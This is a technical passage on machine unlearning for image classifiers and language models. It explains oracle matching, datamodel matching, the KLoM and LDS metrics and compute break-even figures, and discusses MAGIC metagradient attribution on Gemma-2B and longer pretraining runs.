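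Matching minimises the squared distance from the target. Its gradient is 2θ₂, and a step of 0.25 times that gradient halves the weight. Descent on the retain set has only the penalty to work with. Its gradient is 0.02θ₂, and each step removes half a per cent of the weight. Adding equally weighted ascent on the forgotten example gives the rule

θ₂ ← θ₂ − 0.25 · [0.02θ₂ − 2(θ₂ − 1)] = 1.495θ₂ − 0.5.

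| Step | Matching | Descent on the retain set | Descent plus ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.966 | 0.861 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.942 | −0.105 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.896 | −61.2 |

After ten steps, matching has 0.1 per cent of the original gap left and descent has 95 per cent. Ascent begins slowly because its steps are small when the prediction is close to the label, and the trained model fits the label almost perfectly. The steps grow as the prediction moves away. The prediction passes the target at the tenth step, and by the twentieth the squared error on the forgotten example is nearly 3,900, compared with 1 for the retrained model. Stopping at step 10 would have given a fairly good result, but picking that step would have required knowing the target.

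Matching also needs a suitable step size η, because each step multiplies the gap between the weight and its target by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.5, the weight reaches the target in one step. Between 0.5 and 1, it overshoots the target on every step, but by less each time. Above 1, the overshoots grow and matching diverges as well.

### One hundred points in 400 dimensions

Georgiev and colleagues ran the same comparison on the synthetic data where descent plus ascent had overshot. They had drawn the 100 inputs from a standard bell curve in 400 dimensions. Having more dimensions than examples imitates large networks, which usually have more weights than they need to fit their data. The researchers had generated noisy labels from a random linear rule, fitted a ridge model with λ = 4 and chosen five random points as the forget set. They measured the distance between the current weights and θ* after every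 step.

When each step used all the data, matching reached the retrained model much faster than descent. Matching on the retained points alone made almost no progress, so the targets are of little use here unless the fine-tuning includes the forgotten points.

This happens because removing five points should hardly change the model's predictions on the other 95, which it fits closely. The weights therefore have to move at right angles to all the retained inputs, which leaves those predictions unchanged. About 24 per cent of the forgotten inputs' squared length lay within the space spanned by the retained inputs, roughly what would be expected by chance for 95 directions out of 400. But less than 0.01 per cent of the required change in the weights lay in that space. Matching on retained points has no gradient outside that space, so descent moves the weights outside it only because of the penalty.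 The two-input example is the extreme case, because the forgotten input is entirely at right angles to the retained one.

A second dataset, whose inputs varied much more in some dimensions than in others, gave the same pattern.

### The rate with full batches

The paper's first theorem gives the exact distance left after t steps when every step uses all the relevant data. Let X be the matrix of all training inputs, X_R the matrix of retained inputs, I the identity matrix and θ_full the starting model. Then

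descent: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI))ᵗ (θ_full − θ*)

matching: θ_t − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*).

The proof uses the fact that both objectives are quadratic and minimized at θ*, so each equals (θ − θ*)ᵀM(θ − θ*) plus a constant. The gradient is 2M(θ − θ*), so one gradient step multiplies the gap θ − θ* by I − 2ηM. M is XᵀX for matching and X_RᵀX_R + λI for descent.

In a direction orthogonal to the retained inputs, X_RᵀX_R contributes no curvature, so descent multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, which is 0.995 in the two-input example. Matching also includes the forgotten inputs in M, which supply the missing curvature.

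The same formula shows when descent should be faster than matching. A larger λ speeds up descent in the directions where it was slow. In the two-input example, the methods tie at λ = 1, and descent is faster for penalties somewhat above that. The researchers found the same reversal in their experiment, where descent became slightly faster than matching when they raised λ from 4 to 400. For 100 random inputs in 400 dimensions, the curvatures in XᵀX run from roughly 100 to 900, so a penalty of 4 is small by comparison, while a penalty of 400 is within that range.

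### The rate with random batches

Developers train networks on small random batches, and here the advantage of matching no longer depended on the penalty. With batches of five points, matching was faster than descent at both values of λ. The second theorem concerns this setting. For a constant step size η below a certain limit, and inputs that don't all lie along one line, it bounds the expected squared distance from θ*, relative to its starting value:

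matching: at most of order (1 − γη)ᵗ

descent: at least of order 1/t².

Here γ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, divided by the number of points. With matching, a fixed number of extra steps cuts the squared distance by a factor of 100, however close the model already is. Descent must multiply its total number of steps by at least ten to get the same cut.

For matching, the gradient from one example is 2(xᵢ · θ − xᵢ · θ*)xᵢ, which is zero at θ* for each individual example. A model at θ* therefore stays there whichever batch is drawn. The proof combines this fact with a standard result on stochastic gradient descent to get the fast rate.

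For descent, the gradients of the retained examples cancel at θ* only when averaged. Each example's gradient includes the penalty, which shrinks all the weights, but only the examples in the current batch counteract it. A single batch therefore moves the model away from θ* even after the model has reached it. The proof shows that an error of at least η²σ²/2 remains, where σ² is the average squared length of the individual gradients at θ*. A smaller step size reduces this error but slows the approach. For a run of t steps, the best step size is of order 1/t, which leaves a squared distance of order 1/t².

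The experiment showed the same conflict. With λ = 400, the best step size for descent on random batches was about 100 times smaller than with λ = 4. Larger steps still brought the weights closer to θ* in directions at right angles to the retained inputs, but they disrupted the weights in the directions the retained inputs span.

### From ridge regression to networks

Neither theorem applies to a deep network. Both measure distance to a single retrained model, but each retraining run of a deep network ends at different weights. Their rates also depend on quadratic objectives, whose curvature is the same everywhere. Both theorems assume that matching uses every training point. The finding that a 4 per cent sample is enough for most photographs comes only from the image experiments.

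The guarantee that descent on the retain set eventually succeeds doesn't carry over to networks either, because further training hardly changes a network that already fits that set. Weight decay is the counterpart to the ridge penalty in networks, and the researchers trained theirs with a small amount of it. They suggest that heavier weight decay might make descent more effective at unlearning, as a large λ does in ridge regression, but they didn't test this.

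Two observations from the linear case do have counterparts in networks. First, the fine-tuning mixture has to include the forgotten examples, and the match on the forget set improved when their share of the mixture rose. Second, the targets are consistent with each other when they all come from one retrained network of the same design, because that network's weights meet every target. At those weights each example's gradient is zero, just as at θ*, although nothing guarantees that fine-tuning will find them. If a developer instead predicts each example's target separately, there may be no weights that meet all the predictions exactly.

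## Datamodel matching: replacing the retrained model with predictions

Oracle matching requires a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, but not the model's weights. Datamodel matching (DMM) keeps the same fine-tuning but predicts those outputs instead, which turns unlearning into a data attribution problem.

### Linear datamodels

Ilyas and others introduced the linear datamodel in 2022. As Georgiev and colleagues describe it, researchers first train many models, each on a different random subset of the data. For each model, they record which examples were in its subset and what it outputs on one chosen photograph. They then fit a formula that predicts the output from the list of examples.

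Let S₁, …, Sₘ be the subsets and yⱼ the output of the model trained on Sⱼ. The datamodel for the chosen photograph has a constant w₀ and a weight wᵢ for every training example. The fit minimises

(1/m) Σⱼ (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ − yⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where the sum inside the brackets covers only the examples in Sⱼ. With the fitted values β₀ and βᵢ, the prediction for a model trained on any subset S′ is

β₀ + Σ βᵢ, with the sum over the examples in S′.

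A positive βᵢ means that training on example i raises the output on this photograph. The last term of the fit penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. A penalty is needed because there are 50,000 unknown weights, one for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, but only 20,000 equations, one for each model that Georgiev and colleagues trained. Without it, many different sets of weights would fit the runs perfectly.

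Each subset contained a random half of the data, so every photograph was present in about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs and absent from the rest. Each run therefore provides some information about all the photographs. Leaving out one photograph at a time would be far less efficient, because chance differences between two runs usually exceed the effect of one ordinary photograph. The same 20,000 models can be used to fit every datamodel, so a datamodel for a new photograph, or for a new class of the same photograph, requires only another regression.

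These runs are all unlikely to resemble the retraining the developer wants to imitate. The chance that a random half omits 100 particular photographs is about one in 2¹⁰⁰, and such a subset would also lack half of the retain set. The datamodel therefore has to extrapolate from training sets of 25,000 photographs to one of 49,900. Ilyas and others nevertheless found that linear datamodels remained accurate on subsets that were not random.

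A linear formula can still be wrong in simple ways. Suppose the training set contains two almost identical photographs, A and B, of an unusual cat. A model trained on a subset containing either photograph has a margin of 3 on A, and a model trained on neither has a margin of −1. In random halves of the training set, the four possible combinations are about equally common. Ignoring the penalty and all other photographs, the best linear fit has a constant of 0 and a weight of 2 for each photograph. It predicts 0 with neither photograph, 2 with one and 4 with both, so it is wrong by 1 in every case. A linear formula can't represent that adding B raises the margin by 4 when A is missing but has no effect when A is present.

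### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of a datamodel's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and others proposed in 2023. To compute it, researchers train models on new random subsets and record their outputs on one photograph. The score is the rank correlation between those outputs and the datamodel's predictions. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Researchers usually report the average over many photographs.

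Because LDS uses only the order, it doesn't detect errors of scale. Doubling all the weights in a datamodel leaves its LDS unchanged but doubles the predicted effect of forgetting. Unlearning uses the predicted values themselves, so a datamodel with an excellent LDS can still supply targets that are much too low. Training is also random, so two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, and even a perfect datamodel scores below 1 unless the researcher averages many runs for each subset.

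### From datamodel to target

A datamodel could predict the retrained model's output directly, as the constant plus the weights of all retained examples. Georgiev and colleagues rewrite this sum. With S the full training set, F the forget set and R the retain set,

β₀ + Σ_R βᵢ = (β₀ + Σ_S βᵢ) − Σ_F βᵢ.

The bracket on the right is the predicted output of a model trained on everything. The developer already has such a model, so its actual output f(x) can replace the bracket. The target for input x is then

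h(x) = f(x) − Σ_F βᵢ(x).

Georgiev and colleagues call this predictor DM-Direct. It doesn't use the constant or the weights of any retained example, so errors in those tens of thousands of weights no longer affect its predictions. In the example of the two cats, the fully trained model has a margin of 3 on A. If the developer forgets both photographs, DM-Direct predicts 3 − 4 = −1, which is correct, whereas the original formula predicts 0. If the developer forgets only A, DM-Direct predicts 1, but the true margin is still 3 because B remains in the training set.

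A larger forget set works the same way. Suppose the trained model has a margin of 6.0 on a forgotten photograph. The photograph's datamodel has a weight of 2.5 for the photograph itself and weights of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.1 for three others in the forget set. The negative weight belongs to a photograph that makes this one harder to classify, perhaps because it looks similar but has a different label. The weights add up to 3.6, so the target is 6.0 − 3.6 = 2.4. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.998 to 0.917, and the model still classifies the photograph correctly. Using only the photograph's own weight would give a target of 3.5 and a probability of 0.971.

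Georgiev and colleagues fit a separate datamodel for each class and subtract its weights from that class's logit, because the fine-tuning needs a target for every logit.

In h(x), the output f(x) comes from one particular model and includes that model's random deviation from the average, while the subtracted effect is an average over thousands of training runs. DM-Direct therefore doesn't predict the result of any specific retraining run. If the developer applies it to 100 models trained on the full set, it shifts a given logit by the same amount in all of them and preserves the differences between them. This spread is useful because KLoM compares whole distributions of margins. But the spread will be wrong if outputs for a photograph vary more among retrained models than among models trained on the full set, which is plausible when every model trained on the full set has memorised the photograph.

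The average can also understate what one model learned. If a photograph raised its own margin by 3.0 in this training run but by 2.5 on average, subtracting 2.5 leaves 0.5 of its effect in the target.

Georgiev and colleagues compared the predictions with real retrained models on forget set 5, which contains 100 related photographs. They plotted the margins of fully trained models, retrained models and DM-Direct for three forgotten photographs and one that was retained. In each case, the predicted margins closely followed those of the retrained models. KLoM scores also showed a close match for nearly all photographs in the forget, retain and validation sets.

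### The full algorithm

DMM has a compute-intensive stage, which the developer completes before any deletion request arrives, and a stage that takes little compute, which the developer runs for each request. In the first stage, the developer trains models on random subsets, records their outputs, and fits the datamodels to those outputs by regression. When a request arrives, the developer mixes the forget set with a random sample of the retain set, as in oracle matching, and runs the original model on every photograph in the mixture. The developer then subtracts the summed weights of the forgotten examples from each logit to get the targets, and fine-tunes the model as before.

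With 100 forgotten photographs, 2,000 retained ones and ten classes, the targets require 21,000 datamodels. In the published algorithm, DMM draws its retain sample once, while oracle matching draws a new one every epoch. Fixing the sample limits the number of datamodels, because each additional photograph needs ten more.

The targets must come from the original model and stay fixed during fine-tuning. If the developer recalculated them from the current model after every step, the target in the worked example would always be 3.6 below the current margin, so the margin would fall without limit, much as it does under gradient ascent.

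Since DM-Direct predicts the retrained outputs, a developer could keep the original model and correct its answers. Georgiev and colleagues accept this as a practical method for some purposes but give three reasons for changing the weights. Privacy rules may require the developer to delete the original model, which DM-Direct needs. Correcting an answer also requires a datamodel for that input, so every new photograph from a user would need another regression before the system could reply. Finally, a developer may want to give the model to others, who might fine-tune it. They would receive the original weights and could recover the forgotten behaviour by leaving out the correction.

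Fine-tuning avoids these problems if it generalises. Its targets cover about 2,100 photographs, and the fine-tuned model must also produce suitable outputs for all the others. Oracle matching had already shown this was possible with targets from a retrained model.

### When a prediction is wrong

If a target is wrong, fine-tuning still stops, but at the wrong margin. If the datamodel predicts 3.5 for the photograph whose true retrained margin is 2.4, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the distance from 3.5 and reaches zero there. The model has forgotten too little, by 1.1 units of margin, and further training won't help. If the prediction is 0.5, the model forgets too much, by 1.9, but the margin doesn't keep falling to −10 or −50. As long as fine-tuning reaches its targets, the error in each example's margin is no larger than the datamodel's prediction error.

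The developer can't detect errors in the predictions by watching the fine-tuning loss, because that loss measures the distance to the predicted targets and can fall to zero even if every prediction is wrong. To detect them, the developer needs real retrained models for at least some forget sets.

Targets from separate regressions may also conflict, so fine-tuning may produce a compromise that misses many of them slightly. This might help if the prediction errors are unrelated from one photograph to the next, because a short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to reproduce each one. Fine-tuning won't remove an error that all the predictions share, such as weights that are uniformly too large.

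### Results on image classifiers

Georgiev and colleagues tested DMM on the same CIFAR-10 and Living-17 forget sets they had used for oracle matching. DMM's KLoM scores were similar to those of oracle matching, even though it used predictions in place of the retrained model's real outputs. Both DMM and DM-Direct did much better than gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set and SCRUB. DMM also did much better than retraining from scratch with the same amount of computation as its fine-tuning.

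The model's outputs on different photographs approached their predicted targets at different speeds but usually stayed there, as they had with real targets. Like oracle matching, DMM has a mismatch on the worst-scoring retained and validation photographs. DM-Direct predicted well for nearly all photographs, which suggests that much of this mismatch comes from fine-tuning rather than the datamodels.

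These results rest on plots of KLoM against computation, and Georgiev and colleagues report numbers in a table only for accuracy. Five of the nine CIFAR-10 sets show the pattern:

| Forget set | Retrained | DM-Direct | DMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10 random photographs) | 88.48% | 89.97% | 89.90% |
| 4 (10 related photographs) | 88.53% | 89.95% | 89.46% |
| 5 (100 related photographs) | 88.51% | 89.93% | 89.86% |
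| 8 (100 related photographs) | 88.43% | 90.03% | 89.93% |
| 9 (two related groups of 250) | 88.46% | 89.99% | 89.89% |

DMM is 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the retrained models on all nine sets. A faithful copy of a retrained model shouldn't be more accurate than the model it copies. Georgiev and colleagues write in the conference version of the paper that DMM matches the retrained model's test accuracy, and they don't explain the difference in either version.

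In the first row, the forget set is ten random photographs, and DM-Direct only subtracts their weights. This should change the predicted class of very few test photographs, so its accuracy of 89.97 per cent must be close to that of the models it started from. But gradient descent on the retain set, which barely changes a trained network, ended at 88.44 per cent for the same forget set. The most likely explanation is that the columns come from different starting models or different test photographs. If so, the table can still rule out a collapse in accuracy like that of gradient ascent, but it can't show that DMM improves a model or exactly preserves its accuracy.

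### Which weights matter

In the datamodel of a training photograph, the largest weight is usually the one on the photograph itself. This weight is a version of Feldman's memorisation score. Predicting targets from these scores alone would be simpler, since it would require one number per photograph instead of 50,000.

Georgiev and colleagues tried this with DM-Direct on two CIFAR-10 forget sets. On random set 3 it made no difference, because two random photographs rarely affect each other. On set 5, whose photographs are related, the predictions became clearly worse, especially for the photographs with the highest KLoM scores. Similar photographs reinforce each other, so removing them together lowers the margin by more than each one's own weight suggests. In the worked example, leaving out the other weights raised the target from 2.4 to 3.5.

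The researchers also multiplied the memorisation scores by various factors, but no single factor made up for the missing weights, because their sum differs from one photograph to the next. Memorisation scores also predict no change for retained photographs, since a photograph's own weight is subtracted only if it is in the forget set. A retained near-duplicate of a forgotten photograph would therefore keep its original margin, even though retraining might lower it considerably.

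When the researchers used the full datamodels, multiplying all the weights by about 0.9 did slightly improve the KLoM scores on both forget sets. In the worked example, this reduces the total effect from 3.6 to 3.24 and raises the target to 2.76. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a developer could find the best factor in advance, by retraining without one trial forget set, and then use it for every later request. Two forget sets from one dataset are weak evidence that the best factor is always the same.

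They don't explain why the weights are too large. The regression's penalty makes weights smaller, so it can't be the cause, but the half-size training sets may be. When half of the photographs are missing, a remaining one often has no close substitute, so it matters more than it would in the full set. In the extreme case of the two cats, the regression gives A a weight of 2, although removing A from the full set has no effect. A single factor can correct this error on average, but it can't distinguish a photograph whose near-duplicates remain from one whose near-duplicates are also in the forget set.

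### How many models the regression needs

The main experiments used 20,000 models, but Georgiev and colleagues report that 1,000 are enough for effective unlearning. They estimated datamodels from 1,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 models and measured LDS and the KLoM score of DM-Direct, averaged over several forget sets. As they added models, LDS kept rising at the same rate, while KLoM began to level off. The LDS plot spans about 0.2 to 0.5, and the KLoM plot only about 0.7 to 0.8.

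The researchers suggest that the two measures test different kinds of prediction. LDS tests predictions of how outputs vary between random halves of the data, which differ by thousands of photographs. Unlearning removes a small group of photographs, so only that group's weights matter.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the margin on a photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, and the researcher estimates a weight by comparing the average margin with and without one training example. With 1,000 models, there are about 500 on each side, and the standard error is about 0.13. With 20,000 models, it is about 0.03. A photograph's own weight of 2.5 is easy to measure in either case. A weight of 0.05 is too small to detect with 1,000 models, but thousands of such weights together affect the output of a model trained on a random half. The regression is more sophisticated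 than a comparison of averages, but it is subject to the same noise.

The smaller number warrants caution for two reasons. The experiment measured the predictions of DM-Direct, and the fine-tuned models may not be as good. An average over forget sets can also hide poor results on a few photographs. In addition, errors add up in large forget sets. If the errors in 100 weights are independent and each is about 0.13, their sum is typically about 1.3, although the penalty in the regression would remove much of this by setting small weights to zero.

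### TRAK, a cheaper predictor

*Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* presents DMM as a "meta-algorithm", meaning that any method that predicts the outputs better or with less compute can replace the regression. Georgiev and colleagues tried one alternative, TRAK (Park et al., 2023).

TRAK approximates an influence function, the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of one training example. It works from a saved model, so it doesn't need a new training run for every subset. It calculates the gradient for each training example, which shows how that example affects the model's parameters. These gradients are very long lists of numbers, so TRAK compresses them with a random projection and uses the compressed versions to estimate each example's effect. Averaging the estimates over many saved models, or checkpoints, reduces the noise. Georgiev and colleagues used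 300 checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 16,328 numbers.

DMM had worse KLoM scores with TRAK than with regression, as the researchers expected, because TRAK predicts the effects of changing the training data less accurately. DMM with TRAK still did much better than all the earlier unlearning methods given the same fine-tuning budget, so the targets don't have to be very accurate to be more useful than no targets.

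Georgiev and colleagues say TRAK takes a thousandth of the compute that the regression does, but that figure is hard to reconstruct from the published settings. Training 20,000 models on half of the data takes about as much compute as training 10,000 models on all of it, so a thousandth would be ten full training runs. If the 300 checkpoints came from 300 separate full runs, TRAK would reduce compute only by a factor of about 33. A factor of 1,000 would require each run to supply around 30 checkpoints, or much shorter runs. Computing the gradients also takes time.

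### What independent tests would need

Checking these results requires hundreds of retrained models, which Data-Unlearn-Bench (Rinberg et al., 2025) provides. For CIFAR-10, it contains more than 100 models trained on the full dataset and more than 100 retrained models for each of ten forget sets. For Living-17, it has a similar collection with three forget sets. This saves researchers at least 1,100 training runs for CIFAR-10 and 400 for Living-17. They can usually add a new unlearning method with fewer than 100 lines of code.

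The paper describes this collection and its software, and shows how to run gradient ascent as an example. It doesn't compare DMM with other methods, so it adds no evidence about which works best. It also isn't independent of the DMM work, since Rinberg was one of the lead researchers on DMM and the benchmark uses the same datasets, networks and KLoM metric. All the favourable DMM results described here come from the group that devised both the method and the metric.

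Rinberg and colleagues plan to add a different kind of test, the Gaussian Unlearning Score, which measures whether unlearning reverses the effect of poisoned training data. It would be informative for DMM because DMM's fine-tuning directly targets the outputs that KLoM measures.

### The cost of the datamodels

The plots of KLoM against computation include only the fine-tuning, not the 20,000 training runs used to fit the datamodels, which take as much compute as 10,000 full retrainings. For a single forget set, DMM would therefore take far more compute than retraining.

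Georgiev and colleagues reply that this computation is needed only once. The same datamodels work for new forget sets, so the developer can spread the computation over many requests. They also note that other unlearning papers leave out the computation needed for preparation. Their defence is reasonable if there are enough requests, and their figures give a lower limit on how many are needed.

Preparation with 1,000 half-size runs takes as much compute as 500 full retrainings. Fine-tuning takes up to 5 per cent of the compute of a full retraining, so each request saves at least 95 per cent. The savings offset the preparation after at most 500 / 0.95 ≈ 526 requests.

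| Source of the predictions | Preparation, in full retrainings | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on 20,000 models | 10,000 | about 10,500 |
| Regression on 1,000 models | 500 | about 530 |
| TRAK, at a thousandth of the cost of 20,000 models | 10 | about 11 |

These figures exclude the regressions and assume that the alternative is a separate retraining for every request. A developer who collects requests and retrains once a month needs only 12 retrainings a year, however many people ask for deletion. At that rate, 1,000 half-size runs use as much compute as more than 40 years of retraining. DMM would still let the developer respond to each request without waiting for the next retraining.

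The datamodels may not stay usable long enough to justify the computation spent estimating them. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, each starting from a newly trained model. They suggest handling a series of requests by applying DMM repeatedly, but warn that the model may eventually drift so far that the developer has to recalibrate the datamodels. Each round starts from the previous round's outputs, including their errors. The datamodels are also specific to one training procedure and one dataset. If the developer adds new data or changes the network, the datamodels' weights may no longer apply, so the 526 requests have to arrive while the same model is in use.

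Errors would accumulate less if the developer kept the original model and treated all the requests so far as one large forget set, but keeping that model conflicts with the privacy reason for changing the weights. The datamodels raise a similar difficulty. About half of the subset models have trained on any given photograph, and the weights fitted to their outputs record how that photograph affects others. The developer can easily delete the subset models after the regressions, but would have to compute the datamodels again after deleting them.

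Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the regression takes too much computation to be practical except at small scale. Their networks train quickly, but 500 full retrainings of a model like GPT-4 would cost over $50 billion, based on the estimate Hayes and colleagues cite for a single run. Georgiev and colleagues write that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least roughly as much computation as training the original model.

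DMM needs a separate prediction for every class, so the computation also grows with the number of classes. A sample of 2,100 photographs requires 21,000 datamodels for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 2.1 million for the full ImageNet, which has a thousand. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position in a text, and Georgiev and colleagues conclude that applying their method to one would require further techniques.

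## Predicting a retrained language model: MAGIC on Gemma-2B and later tests

For image classifiers, datamodel matching needed thousands of training runs to make its best predictions of the retrained model's outputs, and no developer could afford that many for a large language model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas, who had also worked on datamodel matching, and Engstrom (2025) proposed a way to make such predictions from a single training run and tried it on language models. They hope it will allow "near-perfect unlearning", among other uses, but the paper doesn't test this.

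### Differentiating through a training run

Give each training example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let f(w) be one number measured on the finished model, such as its loss on a particular text. MAGIC calculates the derivative gᵢ of f with respect to each weight, at the point where every weight is 1, and extrapolates in a straight line:

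f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ gᵢ(wᵢ − 1).

Deleting the forget set F sets the weights of its examples to 0, so the prediction becomes f(1) − Σ_F gᵢ. The gᵢ are influence functions, which describe small changes around the full training set. DM-Direct, the predictor in datamodel matching, has the same form, but its coefficients come from a regression over models each trained on half of the data.

Influence functions have a simple formula when a model's loss has a single lowest point. There is no such formula for deep networks, so earlier methods such as TRAK approximate them. MAGIC calculates them exactly with REPLAY, an algorithm that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. REPLAY works backwards from the last training step to calculate a metagradient, which is a derivative taken through the whole of training.

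For example, a model with one parameter θ starts at 0 and takes two gradient steps of size 0.5 on one example with label 1 and loss ½w(θ − 1)². With w = 1, θ goes to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The derivative of the final θ with respect to w is computed backwards, starting with the second step. Raising w strengthens that step, which contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. It also strengthens the first step, by 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, but the second step halves any earlier change, so this adds another 0.25. The derivative is therefore 0.5. For w = 0.9, the linear prediction is 0.700 and the true value is 0.6975. For w = 0, a full deletion, the prediction is 0.25 and the true value is 0. The derivative is exact, but the linear approximation gets worse as more of the example's weight is removed.

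The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, and storing every state would take too much space. REPLAY saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. If it splits the run into ten segments, then splits each segment into ten, and so on down to single steps, 1,000 steps require about 30 saved states and four passes through training. Ilyas and Engstrom say that in practice each output takes three to five times as much computation as training.

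### One specific model and the average model

Two training runs on the same data give different models, so f(w) varies by chance even when w is fixed. For any prediction f̂, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A better method can reduce the first part of the error, but no attribution method can reduce the second, which is the variance between training runs. For example, if retrained models' margins on a photograph average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1, the best prediction is 2.4, and it still has a mean squared error of 1.

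Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that f(w) has only one possible value. MAGIC then predicts how this specific model would have turned out if it had been trained in the same order without the forgotten examples. Datamodels instead predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. A researcher with a perfect method for specific models could also find the average by applying the method to many runs and averaging the results, but couldn't work out how a specific model would behave from the average alone.

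Predicting how a specific model would turn out if retrained has some appeal for unlearning, because DM-Direct subtracts only an average effect. Its target for a model can therefore retain part of what that model learned from the forgotten data, and a group of unlearned models can have the wrong spread. Perfect predictions for each run would avoid both errors, because each would match a possible result of retraining. But each of the hundred models in a KLoM test would need its own metagradients.

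### Smooth training

The method requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the example weights wᵢ changes the derivative only slightly. If raising an example's weight by 0.01 changes the output by some amount, raising it by 0.02 should change the output by about twice as much. Where this fails, no linear prediction works well, even if its slope is calculated exactly.

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite. They measured how smooth training was by training a model three times, on the original data and on two slightly altered versions, and checking whether the parameters kept moving in the same direction from one version to the next. For ResNet-9, they made training smoother by widening the network, placing its normalisation layers before the nonlinear ones and scaling down its final outputs. These changes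 slightly reduced accuracy.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler remedy, which is to train the model for a few hundred steps and treat the result as a fixed starting point. MAGIC then can't account for anything the model learned in those steps. Either way, the developer has to plan for attribution before training, by choosing a smooth procedure and recording the data order. A model trained without these precautions may not be suitable.

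### Random deletions from Gemma-2B

For their largest test, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, on about 270,000 examples of instructions with answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They aimed to predict the model's losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

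They removed a random 1 per cent of the examples, roughly 2,700, retrained with the same random choices and recorded the losses. They then repeated this for other random subsets. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and true losses, was 0.97. TRAK and EK-FAC, another approximation of the influence function, did no better than chance. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods scored about 0.25. MAGIC also scored close to 1 for GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

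MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute terms, which unlearning requires but LDS doesn't measure. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude, so the researchers had to rescale them to plot them on the same chart. The comparison may put some disadvantage on TRAK, which averages over several models and is therefore better suited to predicting the average model than a single run.

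MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent, as one would expect because it approximates a curve with a straight line. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas co-wrote, reports that MAGIC scored 0.91 on another ResNet-9 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. But on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, it scored above 0.99 at both levels of removal. The fine-tuning used a very low learning rate and only 256 steps, which probably kept the curve nearly straight.

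### Long training runs

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on pretraining, which lasts far longer than fine-tuning. They trained language models from scratch on equal parts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. They measured the loss on arithmetic problems that combined operations in an order that did not appear in the training data.

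For a model with 86 million parameters, the full run took 30,518 steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step the calculation moved backwards. At 0.45 per cent, it would double every 154 steps and grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over the whole run. Standard single-precision numbers can't exceed about 10³⁸, so the calculation overflowed and 44.7 per cent of the blocks received no finite score.

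Lee and colleagues then clipped the metagradient whenever it became too large. Every score was now finite, but LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another. Each figure is based on 12 retrained models and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but enough to show that LDS was far below the 0.97 of the Gemma experiment. Lee and colleagues also damped the optimizer to try to make training smoother, but the damped models never learned the arithmetic.

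Attribution over short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and applied attribution to only those steps. LDS was about 0.99 for three checkpoints and 0.86 for the one where the model was just beginning to solve the problems.

| Model | Steps attributed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
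| ResNet-9, full training (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, full training (Chen and colleagues) | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 92M language model, fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | 256 | 0.995 |
| 152M language model, part of training (Lee and colleagues) | 100 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86M language model, part of training (Lee and colleagues) | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| The same | 200 | 0.28 |
| The same | 400 | −0.08 |
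| 86M language model, full training, clipped (Lee and colleagues) | 30,518 | 0.17–0.22 |

The three rows for parts of the 86M model's training use batches of 256 blocks. Accuracy depends on more than the length of training, since the predictions worked well for image classifiers trained for 600 and 2,000 steps. Smoothness and batch size also matter. With batches of 64 blocks, LDS for the 86M model fell to 0.08, but those runs also had more steps, so Lee and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count.

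Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain why longer training makes predictions worse. They studied a method related to MAGIC that predicts the effect of leaving one example out of one training step. Each later step adds a small error, because the method treats a curved response as straight. A higher learning rate makes each error larger, and the errors add up over the remaining steps. In small image classifiers, predictions were almost perfect for examples near the end of training and worse for earlier ones. For Meta's language model Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.67 when the researchers lowered the fine-tuning learning rate by a factor of twelve.

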